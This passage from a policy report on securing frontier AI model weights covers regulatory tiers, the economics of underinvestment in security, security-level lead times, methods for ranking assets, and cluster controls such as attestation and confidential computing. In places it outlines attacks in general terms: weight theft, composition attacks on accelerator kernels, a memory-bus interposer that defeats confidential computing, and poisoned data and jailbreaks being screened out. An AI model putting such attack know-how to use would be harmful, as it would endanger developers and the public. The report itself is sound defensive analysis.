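Customers could split a run between several providers, disguise it as another kind of work or move it to a country with looser rules. Heim and colleagues treat evasion and migration as open problems. They also want the rules to cover companies that supply computing power to themselves, since a developer could otherwise avoid them by building its own site.

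Electricity demand is a good measure of one kind of harm, the shock to the grid when a site suddenly disconnects. Losing a 900 MW campus causes a much larger shock than losing a 40 MW site, whatever the computers were doing.

A rule could combine these bases so that each makes up for a weakness in another. Size could determine which operators must register, because an inspector can check it without seeing any code. Independent capability tests could then determine the tier of the weights, and every site holding a copy would have to meet that tier's requirements. RAND's levels could specify the controls against theft of the weights, and a separate availability rating could set the protections for the hospital work on the cloud campus.

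### Why a company spends too little

Left to choose its own tier, a company has a financial reason to choose one that is too low. Economists often analyse the decision with a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb introduced in 2002, which *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) sets out. It has four quantities:

- *v* is the vulnerability, the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more.
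- *L* is the potential loss. Strictly, it is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks at all.
- *z* is the amount the company spends on security.
- *S(z, v)* is the chance that an attack succeeds after the company has spent *z*.

Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers the chance of a breach, but that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The net benefit of spending *z* is the expected loss it avoids, minus its cost:

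[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until one more dollar avoids exactly one dollar of expected loss.

To find out how much that is, one has to assume a shape for *S*. Gordon and Loeb used two families of functions. In one of them, S = v^(αz+1), where α measures how effective the spending is. This is the same as S = v × e^(−az), with a = α × ln(1/v), so each equal sum of money cuts the remaining chance by the same proportion. The best spending then satisfies a × v × L × e^(−az) = 1, which gives

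z* = ln(avL) / a

Dividing by the expected loss *vL* and writing *k* for *avL* turns this into ln(k)/k. This fraction reaches its maximum of 1/e, or about 37 percent, when k = e (about 2.72). The company should therefore never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss, however effective the spending is. In the other family, S = v/(αz+1)^β, the limit is (β/(β+1))^(β+1) of the expected loss, which is 25 percent when β is 1 and rises towards the same 37 percent as β grows.

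Suppose someone is certain to try to steal a developer's weights, the attempt has a 40 percent chance of success, and the theft would cost the developer $1 billion. The developer's expected loss is $400 million, so the ceiling on its spending is about $147 million. If every $70 million spent halves the remaining chance of theft, the developer does best to spend about $139 million, which brings the chance down to about 10 percent. Beyond that point, another $1 million would avoid less than $1 million of the developer's own losses.

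However, the developer doesn't bear the whole loss. If the thief used the model for fraud and hacking that cost other people another $9 billion, the best amount to spend for society as a whole would be about $372 million, which would reduce the chance of theft to about 1 percent. The extra $233 million would avoid roughly $900 million in expected losses, but nearly all of that benefit would go to others, so the developer has no financial reason to spend it. If the developer's own loss were only $250 million, it would do best to spend nothing, since even the first $1 million would save it only about $990,000.

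Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended the model to such outside losses in 2015. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), they found that the best level of spending for society exceeds the company's own best level by at most 37 percent of the expected outside loss. In the example, that maximum would be $1.3 billion of extra spending, far more than the $233 million that is worthwhile. Because the 37 percent figure is only an upper limit, it can't be used to decide what a particular company should spend.

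Even the ceiling depends on the two families of functions. *SECAdvisor* (2023) mentions a published counterexample to the ceiling and notes that the model's quantities are difficult to estimate for a real organisation. For weights, almost everything in the calculation above would be a guess, including the $9 billion.

The model also treats the chance of an attack as fixed, but a state chooses its targets and tries harder when a target is worth more. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to the model. Over a wide range of starting vulnerabilities, the defender needs to spend more than Gordon and Loeb's formula suggests, and sometimes as much as the whole potential loss.

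*Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) shows that, in the exponential family, the best spending can be zero when a system is already very safe, and also when it is highly vulnerable, because protecting it then becomes extremely expensive. A developer that believes no affordable defence would stop a leading state may therefore rationally defend only against criminals, even if the loss would be enormous.

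Security can take time as well as money. Rosen said that developers would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten controls on suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information, and The Free Press Journal reports that such measures could slow the development of models. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, says that the cost of idle computing time complicates decisions about how to contain and recover from an attack. A developer in a race will count the delay as part of *z* and spend even less on security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

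### Triggers and lead times

A requirement can still come too late if it takes effect only when a model proves dangerous. RAND's SL3 controls take six to 12 months to introduce, and the highest levels take much longer because they depend on buildings, chips and staff. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers cannot add these on short notice. Shielding has to be designed into the walls of a hall. Security features in accelerators take years to develop, so a developer has to ask the manufacturer for them while the chip is still being designed.

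Suppose a suitable building takes three years to complete and the developer orders it on the day its model passes the threshold. Until then, the developer must either leave the weights in a less secure building or stop using them. By the time the new building opens, the model may be several generations old, and a thief may have had it for most of those three years.

Leading AI developers may already have models that need stronger security than they have in place. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a December 2026 Financial Times report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The Free Press Journal reports that US officials had just revealed that both companies had software that could break certain encryption standards. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security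 was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level.

Thiergart's group tries to solve the problem by having developers prepare early, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first version of its standard therefore covers only the items that take years to prepare, and leaves most other controls to later versions. Six months is still a long time to leave a dangerous model under weaker protection, so the developer would have to decide to switch before the model passes the threshold, or pause work on it. Stelling and colleagues likewise recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

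A mandatory rule could separate the two steps in the same way. A campus's size is a poor measure of the harm stolen weights would do, but it is the earliest warning available, because a developer orders its chips and grid connection long before it has a model to test. A regulator could require any campus above a certain planned capacity to include the walls, cable routes and chip features that SL5 needs. Tests of the model would later determine when to begin stricter daily controls, such as escorting visitors and requiring two people for every operation on the weights.

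Some of this money would be wasted on sites that never hold a dangerous model, which gives developers another reason to wait. Work by Gordon and colleagues, summarised in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*, suggests that sharing information about attacks would lead companies to invest sooner, because it reduces their uncertainty and so makes waiting less valuable. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes that the United States run a national programme to make SL5 available in case the government later decides it is needed.

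The serving site could reach SL5, the top security level, before the training campus. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers can already build SL5 sites that only run finished models. Such a site divides its systems into strictly separate parts, uses hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND recommends these sites for national security and emergency response, a narrow set of uses. A thief could still steal the same weights from the training campus.

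## Ranking assets when the harm is diffuse

Within its sites, a developer also has to decide which systems and files to protect first. This is easier on the grid, where a failure happens at a known time and its size can be measured. In July 2024, lightning disturbed a high-voltage line in Virginia, and about 60 data centres switched to backup power. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026), the grid suddenly lost around 1.5 gigawatts of demand. Engineers can compare that figure directly with the loss of a power plant.

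Stolen weights have no such figure. The thief might use them for fraud, hacking or weapons research, through many people and over several years. This is diffuse harm, in which no single event shows the size of the whole. Some of it would also have happened without the theft, because the thief could have used another model. The consequence of a theft is therefore a sum over every month *t* afterwards:

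C = Σ [harm with the stolen model in month t − harm with the best model the thief could otherwise get in month t]

Neither term can be measured in advance, and the second is hard to measure even afterwards. The harm from sabotage is harder still to measure, because the developer may never learn that it happened.

### Six difficulties

When harm is delayed, the developer doesn't get the feedback that engineers get from a blackout. A developer whose weights leaked in March might hear of a wave of convincing fraud the next year and have no way to connect the two. An asset's rating can also depend on the time window used to assess harm. Even a one-year test, let alone NERC's 15-minute one, would miss a backdoor that an enemy plans to use only in a war.

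The counterfactual, meaning what the thief could have had anyway, is easier to study. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research group, found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index of general capability. The gap varies with the measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, while the UK's AI institute estimated four to seven, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions.

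Suppose a stolen model initially lets a criminal group do an extra $500 million of harm a month, and this advantage shrinks steadily to nothing as open models catch up. The total extra harm is half of $500 million times the number of months they take to catch up. Two published estimates of that time, four months and eight months, give totals of $1 billion and $2 billion. An unreleased model would give the thief a longer lead. The gap to open models is the wrong measure for a state with a strong AI industry, which might already have a nearly equal model of its own.

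The value of the weights also decays. In the eight-month case, someone who steals the same weights six months later has only two months of advantage left, which starts at $125 million a month and totals $125 million, a sixteenth of the original figure. If the developer reviewed its rating every 15 months, as grid owners do, the rating would be wrong most of the time. Decay helps the defender only when the thief's alternatives improve. If other closed developers catch up but open models don't, a criminal gains as much from the theft as before. The harm from sabotage may not decay at all, because a backdoor in the training code can pass into each new model.

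Each copy of the weights gives attackers another chance to steal them. Suppose four copies each have a 2 percent chance of theft in a year and a fifth, on a research server, has a 30 percent chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.70, or about 35 percent. Halving the risk to all four well-guarded copies lowers this to about 33 percent, while halving the risk to the fifth lowers it to about 22 percent. The overall risk therefore depends mostly on the least protected copy, but a ranking that lists the copies separately could put that copy last because it sits on a minor machine.

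Assets that are minor individually can matter together, as low-impact sites do on the grid. When a fault hit the Midwestern grid in 2023, about 300 megawatts of small generators tripped together, according to Idaho National Laboratory. In an AI company, a configuration file, a log of failed experiments and a note on cleaning data may each be worth little to a rival but together could save it months of research. If an assessor scores the documents one by one, the folder that holds them may get no protection.

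Shared dependencies cause the opposite mistake, in which a system is ranked too low because it has little value in itself, even though it gives access to everything else. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reports that US water officials preparing for a hurricane in 2017 found that the government's list of priority infrastructure included assets such as major hospitals but left out the water systems without which those hospitals would have to evacuate. The officials told GAO, Congress's auditor, that their sector generally disregarded the list. In a data centre, the management plane is a similar dependency. The Foundation for American Innovation calls it a "blast radius multiplier" because an attacker who controls it can spread across the cluster.

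### Expected loss, risk matrices and replacement cost

The most complete method is to list scenarios, multiply the estimated chance of each by its cost, and add the results. It can handle all six difficulties, because the analyst can put delay, alternatives and dependencies into the scenarios. But the total depends heavily on the rarest scenarios. If a theft has a one-in-100 chance of leading to a $100 billion catastrophe, that scenario adds $1 billion. If the chance is one in 1,000, it adds $100 million, and no past cases show which estimate is closer. When the US government asked states to nominate critical assets, several said they lacked the expertise to build scenarios and model the likely consequences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Those were ordinary assets such as dams and pipelines, whose failures people have seen.

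Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, in which each cell gives a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that little research had tested whether these tables improve decisions, and showed mathematically that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

For example, suppose a chance below 20 percent scores 1, a chance from 20 to 50 percent scores 2, and a higher chance scores 3. A loss below $100 million scores 1, a loss from $100 million to $1 billion scores 2, and a larger loss scores 3. The priority is the product of the two scores.

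| Event | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a model | 19% | $5 billion | $950 million | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Cooling failure | 21% | $110 million | $23 million | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The cooling failure gets the higher priority, although its expected loss is about 40 times smaller, because under the bands 19 percent counts as very different from 21 percent, while $5 billion counts as only slightly worse than $110 million. Such reversals are most likely when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, which is probably the usual pattern in a well-run data centre.

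Whether the worst category gets the highest or lowest number can change the ranking. In a review of 30 petroleum engineering papers, summarised by SPE, the engineers' professional society, the reviewers found that companies use both conventions. If 5 is the worst score on a five-point scale, a frequent but trivial event that scores 5 for chance and 1 for severity has a product of 5. A rarer, worse event that scores 2 and 3 has a product of 6, so it ranks first. If 1 is the worst score, the same judgements give 1 × 5 = 5 for the trivial event and 4 × 3 = 12 for the worse one. The lowest product now has priority, so the trivial event ranks first.

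*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people praise risk matrices most when they have little or no data, as is the case for anyone rating a model theft. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices have many limitations but defends them as a way to get a group talking, and thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. That is a fair reason to use a matrix in a workshop, but a poor reason to let one decide a legal duty.

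A third option is to replace the harm with something easier to count, such as what an asset would cost to replace. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of how attackers copy models by querying them, treats the price of a model as an open question and suggests the cost of the queries as a lower bound. Replacement cost also measures the wrong thing, since a developer that still has its own copy has nothing to replace. It roughly reflects what a thief saves, but not what the thief does with the model. It also ranks a cheap management server near the bottom, regardless of the harm an attacker could do through it.

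Bank regulators faced a similar choice and moved beyond a single measure, scoring the world's most important banks on size, interconnectedness, substitutability, cross-border activity and complexity, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Sizing Up Systemic Risk* (2017). Substitutability, meaning how easily others could take over a bank's work, is close to the counterfactual question about stolen weights. But regulators can draw on banks' accounts, while nobody publishes comparable data on what a stolen model would add to a thief's abilities.

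### Assuming that the attacker is already inside

Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering is a method from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that works on the security of industrial equipment. The laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* states that a skilled and determined attacker "can and will" get into any network it targets, so analysts don't guess how likely an attack is. They assume the attacker has every password, full physical access and expert knowledge of the equipment.

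The work has four phases. A team of engineers and security staff lists the events that would cripple the organisation and ranks them by severity. The team then maps the systems, suppliers and procedures behind the worst events. Next it works out what an attacker would need in order to cause each one. Finally it looks for an engineering change that makes the event physically impossible, such as a mechanical thermostat for a data centre's cooling that no computer can override. If it can't find such a change, it adds ways of detecting the attack.

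Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, explain the ranking with six example criteria for electricity companies. The team scores each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on each criterion and multiplies each score by a weight. The weights are 3 for the area affected, the duration of the outage and the breadth of the attack, 2 for safety and for confidence in the restored system, and 1 for cost. In their worked example, a new power plant loses its control system and then its lubricating oil, which wrecks a steam turbine and costs $42 million in repairs and lost income. The team scores it 1 for area, 5 for duration, 3 for breadth, 1 for safety, 3 for confidence and 3 for cost. The weighted total is 3 + 15 + 9 + 2 + 6 + 3 = 38, or 54 percent of the maximum of 70.

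A silent theft of model weights scores low on the same scale. It doesn't cut the power, stop any machines or endanger anyone on the site, so it scores 0 on area, duration, breadth and safety. It could score 5 for confidence, because the developer can't be sure the thief has gone, and 5 for cost if the loss bankrupts the company. The total is 10 + 5 = 15, or 21 percent, which is far below the score for a broken turbine.

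Freeman and colleagues tell each organisation to choose its own criteria, so a developer could replace megawatts with the loss of secrets, but it would again face the problem of measuring that loss. They also advise a team to reconsider its thresholds and weights if the scores are too close together, and to record why. This is sensible when a company wants to understand its own assets, but in a mandatory scheme it could adjust the weights until its expensive assets fell below the cutoff.

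The dependency maps of the second phase carry over better to AI. Drawing them requires knowing which systems can reach which, not predicting what a thief will do, and an inspector can check them against the network. However, almost everything in a modern cluster connects to something important. If every system inherits the rating of the most valuable thing it can reach, the whole site may end up in the top tier, much as the high-water mark gives a whole system the highest of its individual ratings. The developer can avoid that only by cutting connections.

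The last phase is harder to apply to stolen weights. Dale Peterson's *Consequence and INL's CCE* (2021) argues that organisations with mature security programmes would do better to reduce the consequence of an attack directly. An operator can shorten a cooling failure by keeping spare pumps on site. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so the developer has to reduce the consequence beforehand by keeping fewer copies and making them harder to move.

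### Twenty-three years of national lists

The US government's attempts to rank assets nationwide show how much the results depend on what counts as one asset. In 2003 the Department of Homeland Security had a list of 160 key assets. By 2006 the list had grown to 77,069, including petting zoos and water parks, because the department had asked the states for nominations without a standard method. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered subway stations separately. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's inspector general found no assurance that the truly critical assets were on the list.

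Congress then required a shorter list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the nation. After 2009, the department judged nominations on four kinds of harm: deaths, economic loss, the length of an evacuation and damage to national security. To reach the top level, an asset's loss had to cause serious harm of at least two kinds. By May 2021, the list had 1,404 assets, of which 88 were at the top level. The theft of a model's weights would cause no evacuation and probably no immediate deaths, so a model could reach the top level only if officials judged both the economic loss and the damage to national security to be serious.

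The stricter list also had problems. GAO found that nine of the 12 officials it interviewed at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which now runs the programme, questioned its usefulness, as did all ten infrastructure stakeholders. No more than 14 of the 56 states and territories had sent updates in any year since 2017. CISA officials also said that an attack on many organisations at once could matter nationally even if none of them met the thresholds alone. The problem of small items remained even after the government had spent years refining the thresholds.

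In 2019 CISA began to rank the functions that infrastructure serves instead of the infrastructure itself. It named 55 national critical functions, such as "supply water", and started breaking each one down into systems and then into plants. In principle this deals with shared dependencies, but most of the stakeholders GAO interviewed were not involved in the work, had not heard of it or did not understand its goals.

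CISA then turned to organisations. Its director, Jen Easterly, said in 2021 that the agency was classifying them by their "economic centrality, network centrality and logical dominance" in the national functions (ExecutiveGov, 2021). RAND's *Identifying and Prioritizing Systemically Important Entities* (2023) developed a method for CISA to identify organisations by their potential effect on the functions and rank them by size and interconnectedness. A 2024 presidential memorandum made CISA responsible for listing such organisations but left the method open. Measures of connection work well for a software supplier with thousands of customers but could badly underrate an isolated campus that trains a secret model, since few other organisations depend on the campus.

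The unit of protection changed again in 2026. *CISA, Army Partner to Strengthen Defense Critical Infrastructure Cyber Resilience* (Jamison, 2026) describes a joint project that shifts from designating whole organisations to protecting specific military capabilities. In October, CISA published a strategy that concentrates its resources on systems whose disruption would have the gravest consequences. CISA will also help the White House build a National Risk Register that quantifies risks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. An AI regulator could learn from each of these attempts, but none has produced a figure for harm that builds slowly through the actions of many people.

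### Six assets, three rankings

The example of an imaginary developer with six assets to protect shows how far the methods disagree. The assets are the final weights of its best model, the checkpoints from the training run, its training code and research notes, the management network, the link between its two sites, and the cooling controls. All the numbers below are invented, but a reasonable security team might make each of these estimates.

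The team calculates expected loss using the eight-month lead from the earlier example, so a theft of the final weights costs the world $2 billion. A late checkpoint is worth a little less, but the developer keeps many of them, which makes a theft more likely. The code and notes are on many people's machines, which also makes theft more likely. The team puts the loss for the management network at $2 billion for theft plus $1.2 billion for sabotage and lost time. The link has a low chance of being compromised because the developer encrypts it.

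The team bases its consequence score on the laboratory's scores of 0, 1, 3 and 5 and its assumption that the attacker already has full access, but chooses its own four criteria. Secrets lost and trust in the model afterwards each have a weight of 3, while length of outage and reach into the other assets each have a weight of 2, so the maximum is 50. The table gives the four scores in that order, and the last column gives the estimated cost of producing or buying the asset again.

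| Asset | Expected loss per year | Consequence score | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 5% × $2bn = $100m (3rd) | 5, 3, 3, 0 → 30 (4th) | $500m (1st) |
| Checkpoints | 8% × $1.8bn = $144m (1st) | 5, 5, 3, 1 → 38 (2nd) | $400m (2nd) |
| Code and notes | 10% × $1.2bn = $120m (2nd) | 3, 5, 1, 3 → 32 (3rd) | $250m (3rd) |
| Management network | 3% × $3.2bn = $96m (4th) | 5, 5, 5, 5 → 50 (1st) | $10m (5th) |
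| Inter-site link | 2% × $1.8bn = $36m (5th) | 5, 1, 1, 3 → 26 (5th) | $2m (6th) |
| Cooling controls | 10% × $300m = $30m (6th) | 0, 0, 5, 0 → 10 (6th) | $15m (4th) |

The management network's rank changes the most across the three methods. It ranks fourth when the team credits the developer with guarding it well, first when the team assumes that an attacker controls it, and fifth when the team counts only the cost of replacing the equipment. The final weights, which most people would put at the top, rank first only on replacement cost. The three methods agree on the order of eight of the 15 possible pairs among the six assets.

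Some of that agreement holds when the inputs change. Checkpoints come first or second in every column. Cutting the thief's lead from eight months to four halves all the losses from theft. The management network then rises from fourth to second on expected loss and the cooling controls move above the link, but the checkpoints stay first and the eight agreed pairs keep their order. The code and notes also stay above the cooling controls throughout. The controls would rank as high as the code only if a single cooling shutdown cost more than $1.2 billion.

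All three methods rank the link below the final weights, but its low rank is much less certain. It depends on the 2 percent chance of a breach, which assumes that the encryption works. At 6 percent, the link's expected loss would be $108 million, more than the final weights'. The link would also pass the final weights on the consequence score if the team raised the link's "trust" score from 1 to 3 because an attacker might alter the data arriving at the other site. A developer that used this ranking to justify spending less on encryption would weaken the protection that the link's low rank depends on.

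### Ranking or one high floor

The case for ranking anyway is that a security team has a limited number of engineers each year, and if it doesn't rank its assets openly, habit or the most persuasive manager will determine its priorities. Writing down the numbers also shows which of them matter. In the example, the team learns that it should first find out how many checkpoints exist and who can read them, which it can do quickly, before it spends months debating the thief's lead.

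Applying the strictest security rules to the whole company would also slow research badly. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside a weight enclave, the isolated network that holds everything with direct access to protected weights, and let only tested and signed code run there. They therefore put experiments in a wider isolated network, where software that has not had a full human review can run in confined environments. Some of their building requirements also depend on whether the developer is concerned only about the theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and the theft of research.

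Inside the enclave, however, the same strict rules apply to all systems that train the model, run it, adjust it or study its internal workings, with no ranking among them. The argument for this minimum standard is that an inspector can apply it without knowing who the thief is, how far ahead the model is or how long the harm would take to appear. The inspector only has to determine whether a system can read or change the weights, using network diagrams and a few attempts to connect. The standard also covers every copy of the weights, including one on a weakly guarded research server.

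In the example, the final weights, the checkpoints and the management network would all have to meet the floor, as would the link if the weights cross it. The three methods order those assets differently, but this no longer affects their minimum protection. Ranking is still useful for deciding what to do beyond the minimum, and for the two remaining assets, where all three methods put the code and notes above the cooling controls.

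The floor favours secrecy, leaves out attacks that only stop the machines, and could lead a developer to neglect its code and notes, which come above the final weights in two of the three rankings. A company would have good reason to define "access to the weights" narrowly. A cautious regulator might define it so broadly that the list filled up with minor systems, like the 2006 list, which included petting zoos. The rule does at least reward a developer for disconnecting systems that don't need the weights, as the grid standards reward a power plant for separating its controls.

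The hardest systems to rank never hold the weights but handle the model's inputs or outputs. Thiergart and colleagues count these inputs and outputs as critical assets, because inputs can be doctored and outputs can be used for distillation, but they reserve the weight enclave for systems with direct access to the weights. A server that stores a year of the model's answers would therefore be outside the enclave, and the developer would still have to estimate how much a rival could learn from those answers.

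## Controls inside the computing cluster

Once a developer knows which systems can read or change the weights, it needs controls that work on those systems, and it can't simply copy those of an ordinary data centre. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the auditing scheme SOC 2, with the needs of a site that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It concluded that the standards work well in ordinary data centres but were not written with AI training in mind.

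### Why ordinary standards fit badly

The usual standards rely on important traffic crossing a network boundary, where firewalls can inspect it. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators, which exchange partial results through remote direct memory access. This lets one machine write directly into another's memory without the operating system handling each message. This traffic does not pass through a firewall, and adding one would slow training.

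Recording the traffic to study it later isn't practical either. If each of the 300,000 accelerators on the hypothetical 600 MW campus sends 100 gigabytes a second to the others, together they send 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) a second. A thief who copies a one-terabyte model across the same network over a day adds about 12 megabytes a second, or one part in 2.6 billion of the total.

Monitoring which machines communicate is easier than monitoring what they send. Guo and Tomlinson recommend monitoring who uses which data and models, and how processes communicate inside the site. Training traffic is repetitive, so a storage server that starts sending data to an unfamiliar machine should stand out. This would miss a thief who hides the copying inside a normal training job. Even with a good alarm, operators must decide whether to halt the campus while they investigate, which would cost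 $600,000 an hour if an accelerator-hour is worth $2.

The Foundation also found that the standards don't adequately protect checkpoints, and that the industry has no common vocabulary for incidents such as stolen weights or a poisoned training run. It recommends starting from the SP 800-53 high baseline and writing an overlay for cases where a cluster needs different controls.

NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, analyses threats and gives general advice. NIST plans to follow it with detailed guidelines that draw on its existing overlay for scientific supercomputers. Thiergart's group has written an overlay for the highest security level. In Europe, ETSI has published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026). ETSI uses "shall" for what a platform must do to comply and "should" for recommendations.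 It takes some of its baseline from an earlier standard for consumer devices such as smart home products, and acknowledges that some of those requirements can't be applied directly to an AI platform.

### Separated zones and the management network

An operator can put barriers between the site's four zones so that an intruder who takes over a login server in the access zone still has another barrier to cross. Bulk data enters through dedicated transfer servers that log it.

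This separation gives the least protection inside the computing zone. Accelerators running a training job must exchange data freely, so an intruder on one of them may be able to reach many others. Guo and Tomlinson add that operators sometimes place a gateway for AI agents in the computing zone, which puts a system that accepts requests in the same zone as the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues respond by shrinking the most protected zone to the weight enclave. They also keep all outside data in a physically separate staging area while software screens it for poisoned training examples and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its rules. People review what the software flags. They concede that the best available screening isn't good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

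The management network needs its own barriers because it reaches every machine. The Foundation recommends treating it as "Tier-0", the label for systems that control all the others. This means the operator isolates the network, restricts and monitors the routes to the baseboard management controllers, and checks the companies that supply their firmware. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in these controllers, including leaked login details, insecure remote interfaces and ways to move from the controller into the server. ETSI's ban on remote root logins doesn't help if an attacker can change the server's firmware through the controller.

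A well-isolated management network is still vulnerable to misuse of an administrator's account, because administrators need to change thousands of machines at once. An operator can reduce the damage by sending each update to a few machines first and requiring a second person to approve the rest.

### Signed firmware and code

A digital signature lets a machine check where its software came from. The manufacturer calculates a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key. The chip holds the matching public key, recalculates the fingerprint and runs the code only if the two fingerprints match. Since any change to the code changes the fingerprint, an attacker who controls the server can't get the chip to run an altered version.

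Signing is most valuable for firmware, where malicious code is hardest to remove. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, even when an attacker fully controls the surrounding server. An attacker who compromises the firmware can switch off the protections that depend on it.

Inside a weight enclave, they extend the rule to all code on the accelerators, including kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying matrices. This is easier at the SL5 sites that RAND proposes for running finished models, where the software is fixed, than in training, where researchers constantly change their code.

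A signature shows that someone approved the code, but the code may still have a flaw, and a thief may have stolen the signing key. Attackers can also misuse approved code. For example, one kernel might copy a block of memory and another might send results to the server unencrypted. Each has a legitimate purpose, but a hostile server could extract the weights by running one after the other. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators have no defence against it. They suggest having firmware check the whole sequence of operations, as a 2024 research prototype does, or fusing kernels into larger ones and verifying those. They don't yet know whether either approach would work for training.

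### Attestation, and one control rewritten

Attestation lets a machine prove to others what software it is running. It starts from a hardware root of trust, a component the manufacturer builds into the chip with a secret key that nobody can change. As the machine starts, each piece of software takes a fingerprint of the next one before running it. The chip signs the list of fingerprints with its key. A remote computer then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the fingerprints match an approved list. It sends the key that decrypts the weights only if both checks pass.

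SP 800-53 has a control called IA-3, on identifying devices, that the SL5 draft turns into a requirement for attestation.

| | SP 800-53 catalogue | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Which devices | The organisation chooses, and may cover only a few because the control is hard to apply at scale | All AI accelerators in a weight enclave |
| Which connections | The organisation selects from local, remote and network connections | All three |
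| Proof of identity | Examples include network addresses and standard login protocols; the organisation decides how strong the proof must be | A cryptographic check that relies on a hardware root of trust |
| Role of the server | Not specified | Accelerators check each other without relying on the server |
| Proof of software | Not specified | The accelerator can prove which firmware and settings it started with |

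An operator could meet the catalogue version by checking the network addresses of its office laptops, although an attacker can easily copy an address. An inspector could test the SL5 version by connecting an accelerator with unapproved firmware and seeing whether the others refuse to exchange data with it. The SL5 version covers only accelerators, so for the servers, switches and management controllers in the same enclave, the operator would fall back on the catalogue version and choose for itself.

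Attestation also covers only the machine's state at startup. An attacker who exploits a flaw afterwards may leave the fingerprints unchanged, so Thiergart and colleagues ask for continuous checks and logs that reveal tampering.

### Confidential computing and encryption between chips

Confidential computing combines attestation with a sealed environment for running workloads. On the server's processor, features such as Intel's TDX keep a virtual machine's memory encrypted. Nvidia extends the sealed environment to its accelerators. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) explains that this design trusts only the processor and accelerator packages. Data must therefore be encrypted on every connection between them, including the fast links between accelerators.

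Encryption between chips stops someone from reading the weights by tapping a cable or a switch. The SP 800-53 control on encrypting transmissions lets an organisation choose whether to prevent disclosure, detect changes, or both, while Thiergart and colleagues require both for accelerator links. Encryption gives no protection if one of the accelerators is compromised, because that accelerator holds the keys to its own links.

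Confidential computing is much weaker against someone who can open the server. In a 2025 attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University placed a device between a server's memory and its processor. The memory traffic was encrypted, but they could match repeated patterns to the data behind them and build what Intel (2025) describes as a dictionary from encrypted to plain text. They recovered the secret keys that servers use for attestation, which let them run an unprotected accelerator job that still passed Nvidia's checks.

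Intel replied that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Requiring confidential computing would therefore protect weights from hackers and remote administrators, but the operator would still need guards, locks and escorts to protect the weights from technicians with physical access to the servers.

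Thiergart and colleagues want security built into the accelerator. It would restrict which parts of its memory the server can read, keep its keys where the server can't reach them, and perhaps erase its secrets when it detects tampering. They are unsure whether chips with all these features will be available in time.

Newer hardware encrypts more of the connections inside the cluster. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators and 36 processors, encrypts every connection between them. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that Nvidia's partners would start selling it in the second half of the year. Nvidia describes the protection as covering the full rack, but the 600 MW campus would need more than 4,000 such racks, so its operator would still have to protect the traffic among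 them.

### What confidential computing costs

Operators have long worried that confidential computing would make AI too slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without this protection on one server with eight Blackwell accelerators.

| Job | Performance cost |
|---|---|
| Running a model, well-tuned software | About 1–3% |
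| Running a model, standard software | 30–40% |
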